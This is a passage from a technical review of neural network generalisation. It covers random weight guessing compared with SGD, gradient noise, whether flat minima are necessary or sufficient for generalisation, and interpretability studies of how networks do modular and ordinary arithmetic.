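A more extreme way to remove noise is to skip training. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues repeatedly drew all of a network's weights at random until they found a set that classified every training example correctly. This becomes impractical with more than a few examples, so they used 2 to 32 images from two classes. Their network, a version of LeNet, had over 10,000 weights and could fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images. They reported that the guessed networks were about as accurate on new data as networks trained by SGD.

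Chiang and colleagues grouped the networks by training loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights, and compared only networks in the same group. They acknowledged in slides about the work that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem, which was that Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With weights this large, the loss is already tiny once the network classifies the training images correctly, so training almost stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 from 16 images. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard starting scale, SGD's average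 rose to 96.3%. Guessing was unaffected, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network does not change its classifications.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images, and test accuracy improved in almost every case. Training therefore adds a useful bias when data are very scarce. The experiment does not show how much of this bias comes from noise, since full-batch gradient descent might have produced a similar improvement.

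Researchers have continued to disagree about what guessing can achieve. In 2025, Fan and colleagues cited the small MNIST experiments as confirmation that random and trained solutions behave similarly, but Peleg and Hein's results suggest that this claim needs qualifying. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, for matrix factorisation, guessing generalises worse as networks become wider. This was the first proof that gradient descent has an advantage over guessing. The paper also proves that guessing improves with depth, whereas Peleg and Hein found that it got worse with depth on images. Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of trained networks tended to shrink as the training set grew, which helps to reconcile the experiments.

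Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that guessing can work in principle. They consider a ReLU network with $D$ layers of width $W$, drawn evenly from all the bounded weight settings that fit $n$ examples. If a smaller network with $d$ layers of width $w$ can closely reproduce the true rule, the chance of a wrong answer on new data is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

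up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that the small network corresponds to a large volume of settings in the big one. Settings that fit the data but generalise badly take up much less volume once there are enough examples. No optimiser has to look for simple or flat solutions.

For example, suppose the large network has 10 layers of width 1,000 and the small one has 3 layers of width 10. The large network has about 9 million weights, but the numerator is only 300,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee becomes useful once there are many more than 300,000 examples. The guarantee is weaker if a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. The bound is then of order $W\varepsilon$, so at this width it guarantees nothing unless fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. The theorem shows that training noise is not logically necessary for generalisation, but it does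 not show that trained networks generalise for this reason.

### Training on each example once

Most of the evidence about noise comes from networks that see the same examples many times, but large language models usually see most of their training text only once. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared the two situations using GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text. The paper also used image networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-5m, an artificially enlarged version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images.

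The repeated-training experiments used much smaller samples, including about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text and 50,000 of the CIFAR-5m images. Large batches did better at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower loss on new data, as the standard account predicts. In single-pass training, networks trained with larger batches consistently performed better after the same number of updates. Small batches were still useful because each update needed less computation.

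Noise could make single-pass training worse by leading the network to a different solution, or just by making it jitter around the same path. To find out which, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 2,880 updates, then switched to batches of 512. The loss dropped sharply, then followed almost the same curve, with a delay, as that of a network trained with batches of 512 from the start. Switching from 512 to 64 raised the loss to the small-batch curve.

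Vyas and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions. After a network switched to large batches, its predictions differed from those of a network trained with large batches throughout by about as much as two large-batch networks with different starting weights differed from each other. This suggests that the earlier noise had little lasting effect on the function. The "low-noise" runs in this comparison still used batches of 512, so their conclusion about gradient descent without noise is an extrapolation.

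Some forms of regularisation can help even when a network never sees an example twice and so has little opportunity to memorise it. Weight decay, for example, did improve performance in single-pass training, so the result was not obvious in advance. Noise could still lead a language model to flatter or sharper weights without changing its predictions much. Vyas and colleagues compared losses and predictions, and they note that their simple picture of a shared path does not hold for the weights themselves.

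### What remains of the claim about noise

The claim that noise regularises networks is best supported when training repeats its data. In that setting, small batches add a bias that can improve generalisation, although a fixed penalty can replace them. The bias is against fluctuating gradients, so it favours flat minima only when these fluctuations are closely related to curvature. Language data may be uneven enough to break that relationship.

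Vyas and colleagues' results give little reason to think that noise improves the performance of language models trained in a single pass. Noise could still help when developers repeat scarce text or fine-tune a model on a small dataset. But if smaller batches improved performance in those cases, that alone would not show that flatness was the cause.

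## Is flatness necessary or sufficient for generalisation?

The claim that flatness produces generalisation has several versions. Flatness is sufficient if every flat minimum generalises, and necessary if every network that generalises sits at a flat minimum. A correlation requires only that flatter networks in some collection tend to generalise better. The causal version says that making a network flatter, without changing anything else that matters, would improve its performance on new data.

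A network can generalise well without being flat by ordinary measures of sharpness, because rescaling its weights can make it as sharp as we like without changing its outputs. A fair test of whether flatness is necessary therefore needs a measure that rescaling does not affect, such as relative flatness, which combines the curvature in one layer with the size of that layer's weights.

### Why correlation studies disagree

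Two large studies of trained networks reached different conclusions. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2020) found that measures based on flatness often predicted generalisation better than measures based on the size of the weights, the margins between classes or the course of training. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) found no strong correlation between flatness and generalisation across a range of modern architectures and settings.

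Both can be right because, as Wen and colleagues point out, the correlation between flatness and generalisation depends on which networks we compare. They suggest that the correlation disappeared in the later collection of networks mainly because it included sharp networks that generalised well.

Fan and colleagues show that the relationship between flatness and generalisation can reverse depending on which networks are compared. They measured the volume of the low-loss region around networks trained on MNIST. When they kept the training images fixed and varied the batch size, networks with larger volumes tended to be more accurate on new images. When they varied the number of training images instead, networks with smaller volumes were more accurate.

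The relationship between flatness and generalisation also depends on how the networks are trained. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared 240 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Flatter networks had smaller generalisation gaps among those trained without regularisation, but not among those trained with both sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Pooling groups like these can hide or reverse a trend that holds within one of them.

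### When the flattest solutions generalise

Sufficiency is easier to test with mathematics, because one flat solution that generalises badly refutes it. Wen and colleagues studied a task in which each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. They asked whether every perfect fit with the lowest possible Hessian trace generalises, and whether SAM generalises in practice. The answers differ between four very similar two-layer ReLU networks.

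| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant that a hidden unit adds to its weighted inputs. The simplified batch normalisation divides each unit's activity by its typical size over the training set. The simplified layer normalisation divides the activity of all the units by their combined size on the current input. The batch normalisation result requires an unusually complete training set, although SAM generalised without one.

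For the network without a bias, a low trace limits the total size of the weights, which limits how complicated the function can be. The number of examples needed to generalise grows only slightly faster than $d$.

Adding a bias makes it possible to build a lookup table that is as flat as any solution can be. Take $d=3$, so that there are eight possible inputs, and suppose that four of them are in the training set. With squared error, the trace at a perfect fit is twice the average squared sensitivity of the output to the weights. For one training example, this squared sensitivity is

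$$4\sum_j v_j^2+\sum_j a_j^2,$$

where the sums run over the active hidden units, $a_j$ is a unit's activity and $v_j$ is its outgoing weight. The 4 is the squared length of the input, counting the constant 1 that the bias multiplies. Each unit contributes at least $4|v_ja_j|$, and the products $v_ja_j$ must add up to the correct answer, 1 or −1. The squared sensitivity is therefore at least 4, and the trace is at least 8.

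The lookup table uses one hidden unit for each training example. For the input $(1,1,1)$, the unit's activity is

$$\sqrt2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2),$$

and its outgoing weight is $1/\sqrt2$. The three numbers add up to 3 at $(1,1,1)$ and to at most 1 everywhere else, so the unit is active only for its own example. There its activity is $\sqrt2$, and the squared sensitivity is $4\times\tfrac12+2=4$. With a similar unit for each of the other examples, the trace is 8, the lowest possible value. But the network outputs 0 for all four inputs outside the training set.

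Another network reaches the same trace with four units, whose activities are

$$\sqrt2\,\mathrm{relu}(\pm x_1\pm x_2-1),$$

with one unit for each combination of signs. Only the unit whose signs match the first two inputs is active, again with activity $\sqrt2$. Its outgoing weight is $1/\sqrt2$ if the signs agree and $-1/\sqrt2$ if they differ. This network ignores $x_3$ and gets all eight inputs right.

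The trace is the same for these two solutions, although one is right on half of the inputs and the other on all of them. The difference would be far greater in Wen and colleagues' experiments, which used 100 training examples with 30 binary coordinates each. The lookup table would be right on 100 of about 1.07 billion possible inputs. A unit without a bias cannot pick out one example in this way, because it is active at one input in each opposite pair unless its weighted sum is zero at both.

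Reducing sharpness can make generalisation worse. Wen and colleagues ran SAM on one example at a time and compared it with full-batch gradient descent with weight decay. For the network with a bias, SAM reached a much flatter solution that generalised much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs.

With layer normalisation, SAM generalised almost perfectly, even though an equally flat solution exists that acts as a lookup table. Something other than the trace must have led SAM to the better solution, but Wen and colleagues could not identify what. So even when SAM makes a network both flatter and better at generalising, we can be less confident that flatness caused the improvement.

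### Flat compared with what?

Flatness is not sufficient for generalisation even in convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped and lacks the separate valleys of a neural network's loss. *Flat Minima and Generalization*, which Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren presented at ICML in 2026, shows that flat solutions to these problems can do badly on new data and sharper ones can do well. In this setting, some sharpness-aware methods find flat solutions that generalise poorly, while others fail to find flat solutions at all.

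Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, object that these examples are artificial. The convex counterexample uses specially designed losses and needs one of the inputs to be 0 in every training example. The training loss can then be flat in a direction where the loss on new data is not.

Vardhan and colleagues prove a positive result for a more natural kind of data, in which the inputs are random Gaussian vectors and the label depends on only a few directions in the input space (a multi-index model). Their network has two layers, no bias and more hidden units than training examples.

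Because of rescaling, calling a solution flat says very little on its own, but there is a limit to how flat rescaling can make it. Take a ReLU unit with incoming weights of length 1 and outgoing weight $a$. If we multiply the incoming weights by $\alpha$ and divide the outgoing weight by $\alpha$, the unit's contribution to the trace is proportional to roughly

$$\frac{a^2d}{\alpha^2}+\alpha^2.$$

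This is at least $2|a|\sqrt d$. A solution therefore has a minimum trace that depends on its outgoing weights, and we can compare solutions by this minimum.

Solutions whose hidden units respond to the wrong directions need larger outgoing weights to fit the labels. Vardhan and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the trace of such a solution is at least about $\sqrt n$ times the lowest possible value, however we rescale its weights. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

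A second theorem shows that solutions within a constant factor of the lowest trace generalise when the labels follow a sum of simple rules, each depending on one direction. The network must be able to reproduce the rule almost exactly, and the labels must contain very little noise, with a standard deviation of at most about $m^{-1/2}n^{-1/2-\varepsilon}$ for $m$ hidden units. The extra loss on new data is then at most of order $n^{-\varepsilon}$, for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5.

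Suppose that there are 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units, and that the labels have a typical size of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem gives:

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest allowed noise | Extra loss on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000007 | 0.01 |

The guarantee is useful only when the labels are almost noiseless. With more noise, every function that fits the labels perfectly has to bend to match the noise, so good and bad solutions become similarly sharp.

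The theorem also holds, with high probability, for only one solution at a time. Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet extend it to all the flattest solutions at once. This matters because the solution that training finds depends on the data, and it might be one of the rare exceptions.

Their experiments used 100 inputs, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units. The flattest solutions they found generalised in most settings, but not when a ReLU network learned a ReLU rule that depended on a single direction, or when the rule depended on half of all the directions and was too complicated for a two-layer network.

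These results are consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that the flattest solutions generalise in networks without a bias. Vardhan and colleagues say that their theorems also extend to networks with a bias. They argue that the lookup table would not work on Gaussian inputs, because it requires a plane for each training example that separates it from all the others.

In high dimensions, however, such planes normally exist. With 100-dimensional Gaussian inputs, a training example lies at a distance of about 10 from the origin, while the other 499 typically reach no further than about 3 in the same direction. A unit with a bias could therefore still pick out a single example. The extension looks doubtful unless it excludes such units.

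### Becoming too flat too early

A network can also reach a flat region before it has learned anything. *When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026), an article from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, describes experiments from *Flatland*, another ICML 2026 paper. Galli, Bartolomaeus and their co-authors developed methods that keep the step size near the largest value at which training is stable. These methods often pushed networks into regions with the lowest sharpness possible in the experimental setting.

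Some networks reached the minimum sharpness very early and then stopped improving. Their accuracy stayed close to random guessing because the gradients for the hidden layers had become too small for those layers to learn useful features. Other networks stayed slightly above the minimum sharpness and often reached high test accuracy. Limiting the largest steps could turn the first kind of run into the second.

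The two-weight network $f(x)=uvx$ has a similar trap at $(0,0)$, where the trace of the Hessian is 0, compared with 2 at the flattest minimum, $(1,1)$. At $(0,0)$ the network outputs 0 for every input, and gradient descent cannot leave because the gradient is zero.

Aiming for as much flatness as possible can stop a network from learning, because large training steps can favour flatness too strongly for it to fit the data. These stalled networks are not counterexamples to the claim that flat minima generalise, since they have not fitted their training data.

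### Pushing networks away from flatness

The most direct evidence for necessity comes from Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They first studied grokking in a two-layer transformer, which they trained on modular arithmetic for a million steps, using half of the examples and strong weight decay. Relative flatness stayed high while the network memorised, and fell sharply at about the time it began to generalise. (A lower value means a flatter minimum.)

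They compared this with neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer represents all examples of a class in nearly the same way. The clustering began earlier, during memorisation. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on clustering, its accuracy and relative flatness hardly changed, so clustering is not necessary for good performance on this task.

The timing is consistent with flatness causing generalisation, but also with a common cause of both. Weight decay could be such a cause, because it shrinks the weights, and the formula for relative flatness includes their size.

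Han and colleagues therefore changed the training objective to reward high values of relative flatness, a measure that increases with sharpness. This pushed networks towards sharper solutions, but all of them still reached almost 100% training accuracy.

| Network | Dataset | Held-out accuracy, normal training | Held-out accuracy, pushed towards sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
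| Vision transformer | ImageNet-100 | 42% | 38% |
| TinyBERT | SST-5 (film reviews) | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2 | SST-5 (film reviews) | 45% | 37% |

When Han and colleagues removed the reward partway through training, accuracy rose to about the normal level. Relative flatness fell from 2,209.94 just before the removal to 1.91 at the end on CIFAR-10, and from 22,212.75 to 313.22 on ImageNet-100. They conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, though they also describe it more cautiously as "potentially necessary".

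### What else the intervention changes

The reward affects more than flatness. Han and colleagues calculated it with the substitute that Opazo later criticised, which is the product of the squared size of the last layer's weights, $\lVert W\rVert^2$, the squared length of the features, and the uncertainty of the prediction, $1-\lVert p\rVert^2$. Rewarding this product directly encourages large weights and uncertain predictions.

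To keep training stable, Han and colleagues fixed the length of the features at 1 and capped the size of the last layer's weights. On CIFAR-10, the cap was 50, so $\lVert W\rVert^2$ could be at most 2,500. The uncertainty is highest when all ten classes get the same probability, which makes it 0.9. The substitute could therefore be at most 2,250, and its measured value was 98% of that. On ImageNet-100, the cap was 150, so the substitute could be at most 22,275, and its measured value was 99.7% of that.

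The networks' predictions, at least in the softened form that the reward uses, were therefore close to the greatest uncertainty the measure allows. The reward was also very strong. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the training objective by about 22, whereas guessing evenly among the classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3. The intervention trained the networks to put the correct class only slightly ahead of the others, which could easily harm accuracy on new images whether or not flatness matters.

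When Han and colleagues removed the reward from the ResNet's training, they also raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, let it decay gradually, introduced weight decay and stopped fixing the length of the features. The recovery shows that the damage was reversible, but any of these changes could have contributed to the recovery.

Milder versions of the intervention give evidence that flatness is not strictly necessary for generalisation. With a tenth of the reward, relative flatness stayed high but accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With a weight cap of 20, relative flatness was still high and accuracy was about 75%. A better causal test would change flatness while keeping prediction confidence and weight size fixed.

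The theory behind relative flatness also requires representative training examples, because otherwise a flat network can place new examples near the wrong class. Han and colleagues estimated how far the features were from meeting this condition during grokking. The gap began to shrink as accuracy on new examples started to rise, and reached zero when that accuracy reached 100%.

This supports the theory but makes the role of flatness harder to isolate. Before the jump, the condition does not hold, so the theory makes no prediction. At the jump, the features become representative and the minimum becomes flat at about the same time, so the change in the features could explain the improvement, with flatness as a side effect.

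Han and colleagues also note that pushing networks away from flatness harms them, but encouraging extra flatness does not help much. They suggest that ordinary SGD may already find flat enough minima, and that relative flatness may be more useful as a diagnostic than as a training target.

### Regularised networks that are sharper and better

Mason-Williams and colleagues found the opposite pattern with the same type of network on the same dataset. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in six ways, each from the same ten random starts and with the same order of examples. The accuracy gap in the table is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

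| Training method | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 28.1 points | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 points | 59.8 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 points | 75.1 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 points | 88.8 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 points | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 points | 4,971 |

The most accurate networks were the sharpest by this measure, and the least accurate were the flattest. Every regularised group was also sharper than the unregularised one by two other measures. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar, but on TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, SAM alone did not make networks sharper.

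The best networks scored more than twice as high on relative flatness as the ones Han and colleagues had deliberately made sharp, yet they were 31 percentage points more accurate. This conflicts with the claim that low relative flatness is necessary. The use of a substitute cannot explain the conflict, because the substitute is never smaller than the exact value, so the best networks would look at least as sharp if measured with it. Differences in how the two groups implemented the measure might account for some of the gap.

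Relative flatness is not sufficient for generalisation here either. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the same network on completely random labels, its relative flatness score was 47.1. That made it about 100 times as flat on this measure as the network with 90.8% accuracy.

Confidence may explain much of this. For cross-entropy, the curvature from one class is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its predicted probability. This product is about 0.0001 when $p=0.9999$ and 0.09, about 900 times as large, when $p=0.9$. The unregularised network fitted every training image with extreme confidence. The network with augmentation and SAM reached only about 97.7% training accuracy, so it was probably less confident, which would make it look sharper.

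Han and colleagues' reward also lowered confidence, but it reduced accuracy, whereas augmentation improved accuracy. If relative flatness mostly reflects confidence in both experiments, a good network can have high or low relative flatness, depending on why it is confident.

Another interpretation, from Mason-Williams and colleagues, is that sharpness reflects how complicated or tightly constrained the learned function is. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. The solutions became sharper as the gap narrowed, although every network still classified all the new points correctly. This fits the idea that a tight boundary between classes needs more precise weights. In this task, sharpness reflects the difficulty of the boundary rather than a failure to generalise.

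Mason-Williams and colleagues also varied the radius $\rho$ within which SAM looks for the worst nearby loss. Raising $\rho$ from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced test accuracy from 83.5% to 62.9%, although relative flatness was similar, at 4,876 and 4,156 respectively. Greater sharpness does not by itself make networks better, and they leave the question of cause open.

Their result for SAM does not directly contradict Foret and colleagues, who found that SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. That eigenvalue measures the loss's curvature in its most sharply curved direction, and it can fall while relative flatness rises.

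### Good and bad minima as data grow

Fan and colleagues estimated the volume of a basin by moving a trained network's weights in 500 random directions and measuring how far they could go before the training loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1. They scaled each direction to the size of the weights, so that rescaling the weights would affect the estimate less. The estimate covers only the part of the basin that straight lines from the trained weights can reach.

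One study compared networks on the same small training set, after training some of them on additional images. When the additional images had wrong labels, the networks generalised poorly and had smaller basins on the original set. Adding as few as 3% more images with wrong labels made a noticeable difference. Adding correctly labelled images also led to smaller basins on the original set, although it improved generalisation.

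Small basins contain both the solutions that generalise worst and those that generalise best. On a small training set, training normally finds large basins, whose solutions fall between these extremes. This explains why training avoids very bad solutions but needs more data to find the best ones.

Basins also shrink as the training set grows, because each new example rules out some weights that fitted the earlier ones. For one MNIST network, the largest distance fell roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.18}$, where $D$ is the number of examples. Going from 600 examples to 60,000 would reduce it to about 43% of its original value. Basins that generalise badly shrink faster, and most disappear once the new examples raise their loss above the threshold. Solutions that were relatively sharp on the small set are then the flattest that remain.

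These results contradict the claim that the flattest solution is always the best, but they are compatible with flatter solutions tending to be better when the training set is fixed. Fan and colleagues found that, on a fixed training set, SAM and small batches both led to larger basins and better accuracy. They suggest that flatness matters most when the training set is large enough to represent the full data but small enough that networks still differ in accuracy. The theory of relative flatness has a similar condition, that the training data be representative, and 1% of MNIST may not meet it.

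Fan and colleagues' results on grokking appear to directly contradict those of Han and colleagues. They trained a network with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic, using about a third of the possible examples. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose greatly, but the volume of the basin shrank steadily. By this measure, the network moved from a flat minimum to a sharp one as it learned to generalise.

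The two studies measured different things in different networks. Relative flatness uses the curvature at one point and covers only the last layer. Basin volume is the size of the region, across the weights of every layer, where the loss stays below a threshold. The last layer could become flatter while the weights that compute the network's features need to be more precise. The studies therefore do not refute each other, but neither shows that networks generally become flatter, or sharper, when they grok.

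## Does good generalisation show that an algorithm was learned?

Generalisation does not strictly require structured computation, because averaging the answers to similar examples can be enough. Nearest-neighbour classification gives a new input the most common answer among the most similar training examples. Kernel regression takes a weighted average of all the training answers, with more weight on those from similar examples. Both methods compare new inputs with stored training examples instead of working out a rule.

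### Smoothing between examples

Suppose that each input is a string of four binary digits and the correct answer is the first digit. We know the answer for every string except 1011. The strings that differ from it in one digit are 0011, 1111, 1001 and 1010, with answers 0, 1, 1 and 1. The majority answer is 1, which is correct. The same method works whichever string is left out, although it treats all four digits alike.

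The same vote fails on parity, where the answer is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones. Changing any digit flips the answer. The string 1011 has three ones, so its answer is 1, but all four neighbours vote for 0. The vote is wrong whichever string we hold out, so it does worse than guessing even though we know the other 15 answers.

Taking votes from further away doesn't help. Let every known string vote, and multiply its vote by a number $q$ between 0 and 1 for each digit in which it differs from the new string. If the strings have $n$ digits and we know all the other answers, the votes for the right answer minus the votes against it come to

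$$\sum_{d=1}^{n}\binom nd(-q)^d=(1-q)^n-1,$$

which is negative for every $q$. With seven digits and $q=\tfrac12$, the same method correctly tells whether each of the 128 strings has more ones than zeros when we hold it out. Even for a close case like 1111000, the right answer wins by 0.91.

A neural network can do this kind of smoothing. The number of digits in which an input differs from a stored string is a weighted sum of the input's digits plus a constant, so one hidden unit per stored string, with an exponential activation, can compute the weight of that string's vote. Such a network generalises on the "more ones than zeros" task even though it contains only stored examples.

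Smoothing fails on parity only because we measured similarity by counting differing digits. If each differing digit flipped the sign of a vote, the method would classify every held-out string correctly, but we would have built parity into it. A network's hidden layers can learn a better measure of similarity from the data. We can therefore claim only that a network has to do more than smooth between the raw inputs when similar inputs have different answers.

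Fixed measures of similarity also have drawbacks on easier tasks. Frontier's *Rules-and-facts model for simultaneous generalization and memorization in neural networks* (2026) summarises work by Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová on learners that must pick up a simple rule while memorising some randomly labelled examples. According to the summary, a suitable kernel method can recall every random label and still reach its best error on the rule. But with squared error, a hundred times as much data reduces that error at most about tenfold, whereas the best possible learner's error falls a hundredfold. On photographs of cats and dogs mixed with randomly labelled cars, fixed kernels had to trade recall against test error, while the features learned by a four-layer convolutional network allowed perfect recall at the best test error.

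### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition resembles parity in that changing either number by 1 changes the answer. Networks that learn it from part of the addition table must do more than smooth between examples, but they may not all do it the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which lets a network combine its inputs differently for each example, and others had constant attention, which always combines them in the same way. Zhong and colleagues examined one network of each type in detail, and found that both had perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles.

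The network with ordinary attention appeared to add angles, like the one that Nanda and colleagues had described. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock. The network with constant attention used a method they call the Pizza, which works from the midpoint of the two positions. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre to 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 8 and 8 lies on the same line, extended through the centre. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, so the line identifies the answer.

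If $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers, the two methods give a possible answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos(w(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}2\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When two numbers are opposite, like 1 and 7 on a clock, the midpoint is the centre and gives no information about the sum. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but on one of the network's circles, numbers that differ by 26 come close, and the factor is only 0.03. On its two other main circles, the factor for these pairs is 0.53 and 0.34, so the network can still compute the answer by combining circles.

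| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the score's sensitivities to the two inputs | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Most of the networks fitted neither description cleanly. Among networks with perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study. Perfect accuracy therefore wasn't enough to tell which algorithm a network used, and in most cases nobody had identified one.

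Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different. They took one network of each type published by Zhong and colleagues and examined the signals entering the first hidden layer. In both networks, the signals for one frequency formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two positions on a circle, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each hidden unit most strongly. The patterns were almost the same for ordinary and constant attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

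Zhong and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns the final scores, while the later study concentrates on the first layer. Two networks could work the same way in the first layer and still compute their scores differently, so the dispute is partly about how much two mechanisms must have in common to count as the same algorithm.

McCracken and colleagues describe both methods as one abstract procedure for narrowing down the answer, and predict how many frequencies it should need as the modulus grows. Their theorem assumes that the network uses randomly chosen frequencies. With five frequencies at modulus 59, there is at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score. At modulus 5,900, nine frequencies are enough for the same guarantee, although a table of answers would be 10,000 times as large. In trained networks, the number of frequencies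 grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. This slow growth is a good reason to call the mechanism an algorithm, however the dispute over its details is resolved.

### The same picture from different internals

Two networks can also give the same output while one is far more orderly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw a skull by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. One evolved on Picbreeder, a former website where people bred pictures, and the networks that drew them, by repeatedly choosing among variants. Kumar and colleagues gave the other network the same layout with new random weights and trained it by SGD to match the colour of every pixel, so that the two skulls look the same.

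Because the input is a position, Kumar and colleagues could also draw each hidden unit's response as a picture. In the evolved network, symmetry appeared early and persisted, and different units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The SGD network had irregular patterns in all 12 hidden layers and no symmetry until the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while similar changes in the SGD network distorted the picture.

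Kumar and colleagues tested whether the SGD network might be equally orderly in combinations of units instead of single ones. The difference remained when they tried other combinations and when they moved the weights in random directions, which does not depend on the choice of units.

SGD trained on every pixel, so the experiment had no held-out data and does not measure generalisation. It does show that even testing a network on every possible input may not reveal how the network computes its outputs. Kumar and colleagues argue that disorder would matter when a network has to learn something new or fill gaps in sparse data.

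Training can also favour one way of dividing a function between layers over another, without affecting accuracy. *Learning the identity* (2026) finds this in a two-layer linear network trained to return its input unchanged. Label noise similarly favoured some settings of the two-weight network over others.

Follow-up work suggests that gradient descent does not always lead to disorder. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed hidden units that duplicated others and retrained the rest. In one case this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units showed clearer symmetry. To measure order, they changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero,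 so which connections remained mattered more than how many. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and was lower in shallower and deeper networks.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, went further and rewarded order during training. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity, and penalised the first network when the reconstruction was poor. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular internals. Sheppard and colleagues then applied the method to division modulo 97, where a transformer with weight decay alone fitted its training data within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalise. With the best version of the penalty added, the typical network generalised in about a twelfth as many steps.

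This is the most direct evidence here that orderly internals help a network to generalise. But the penalty may also push the activity into fewer dimensions, which could help for other reasons, and the transformer with weight decay alone eventually generalised too. Smoothing between raw inputs also fails on this task, so the result may not carry over to tasks where it works.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

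Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their methods look less tidy than those of networks trained only on arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models ranging from about 6 to 70 billion weights, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 short prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", to find the relevant parts of each model and another 100 to check them. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

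To find the parts involved, the researchers replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the final position, where later layers produced the answer. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to produce the answer.

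Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to patterns of this kind. They conclude that the model adds up the effects of many narrow rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than memorising answers or following a single algorithm.

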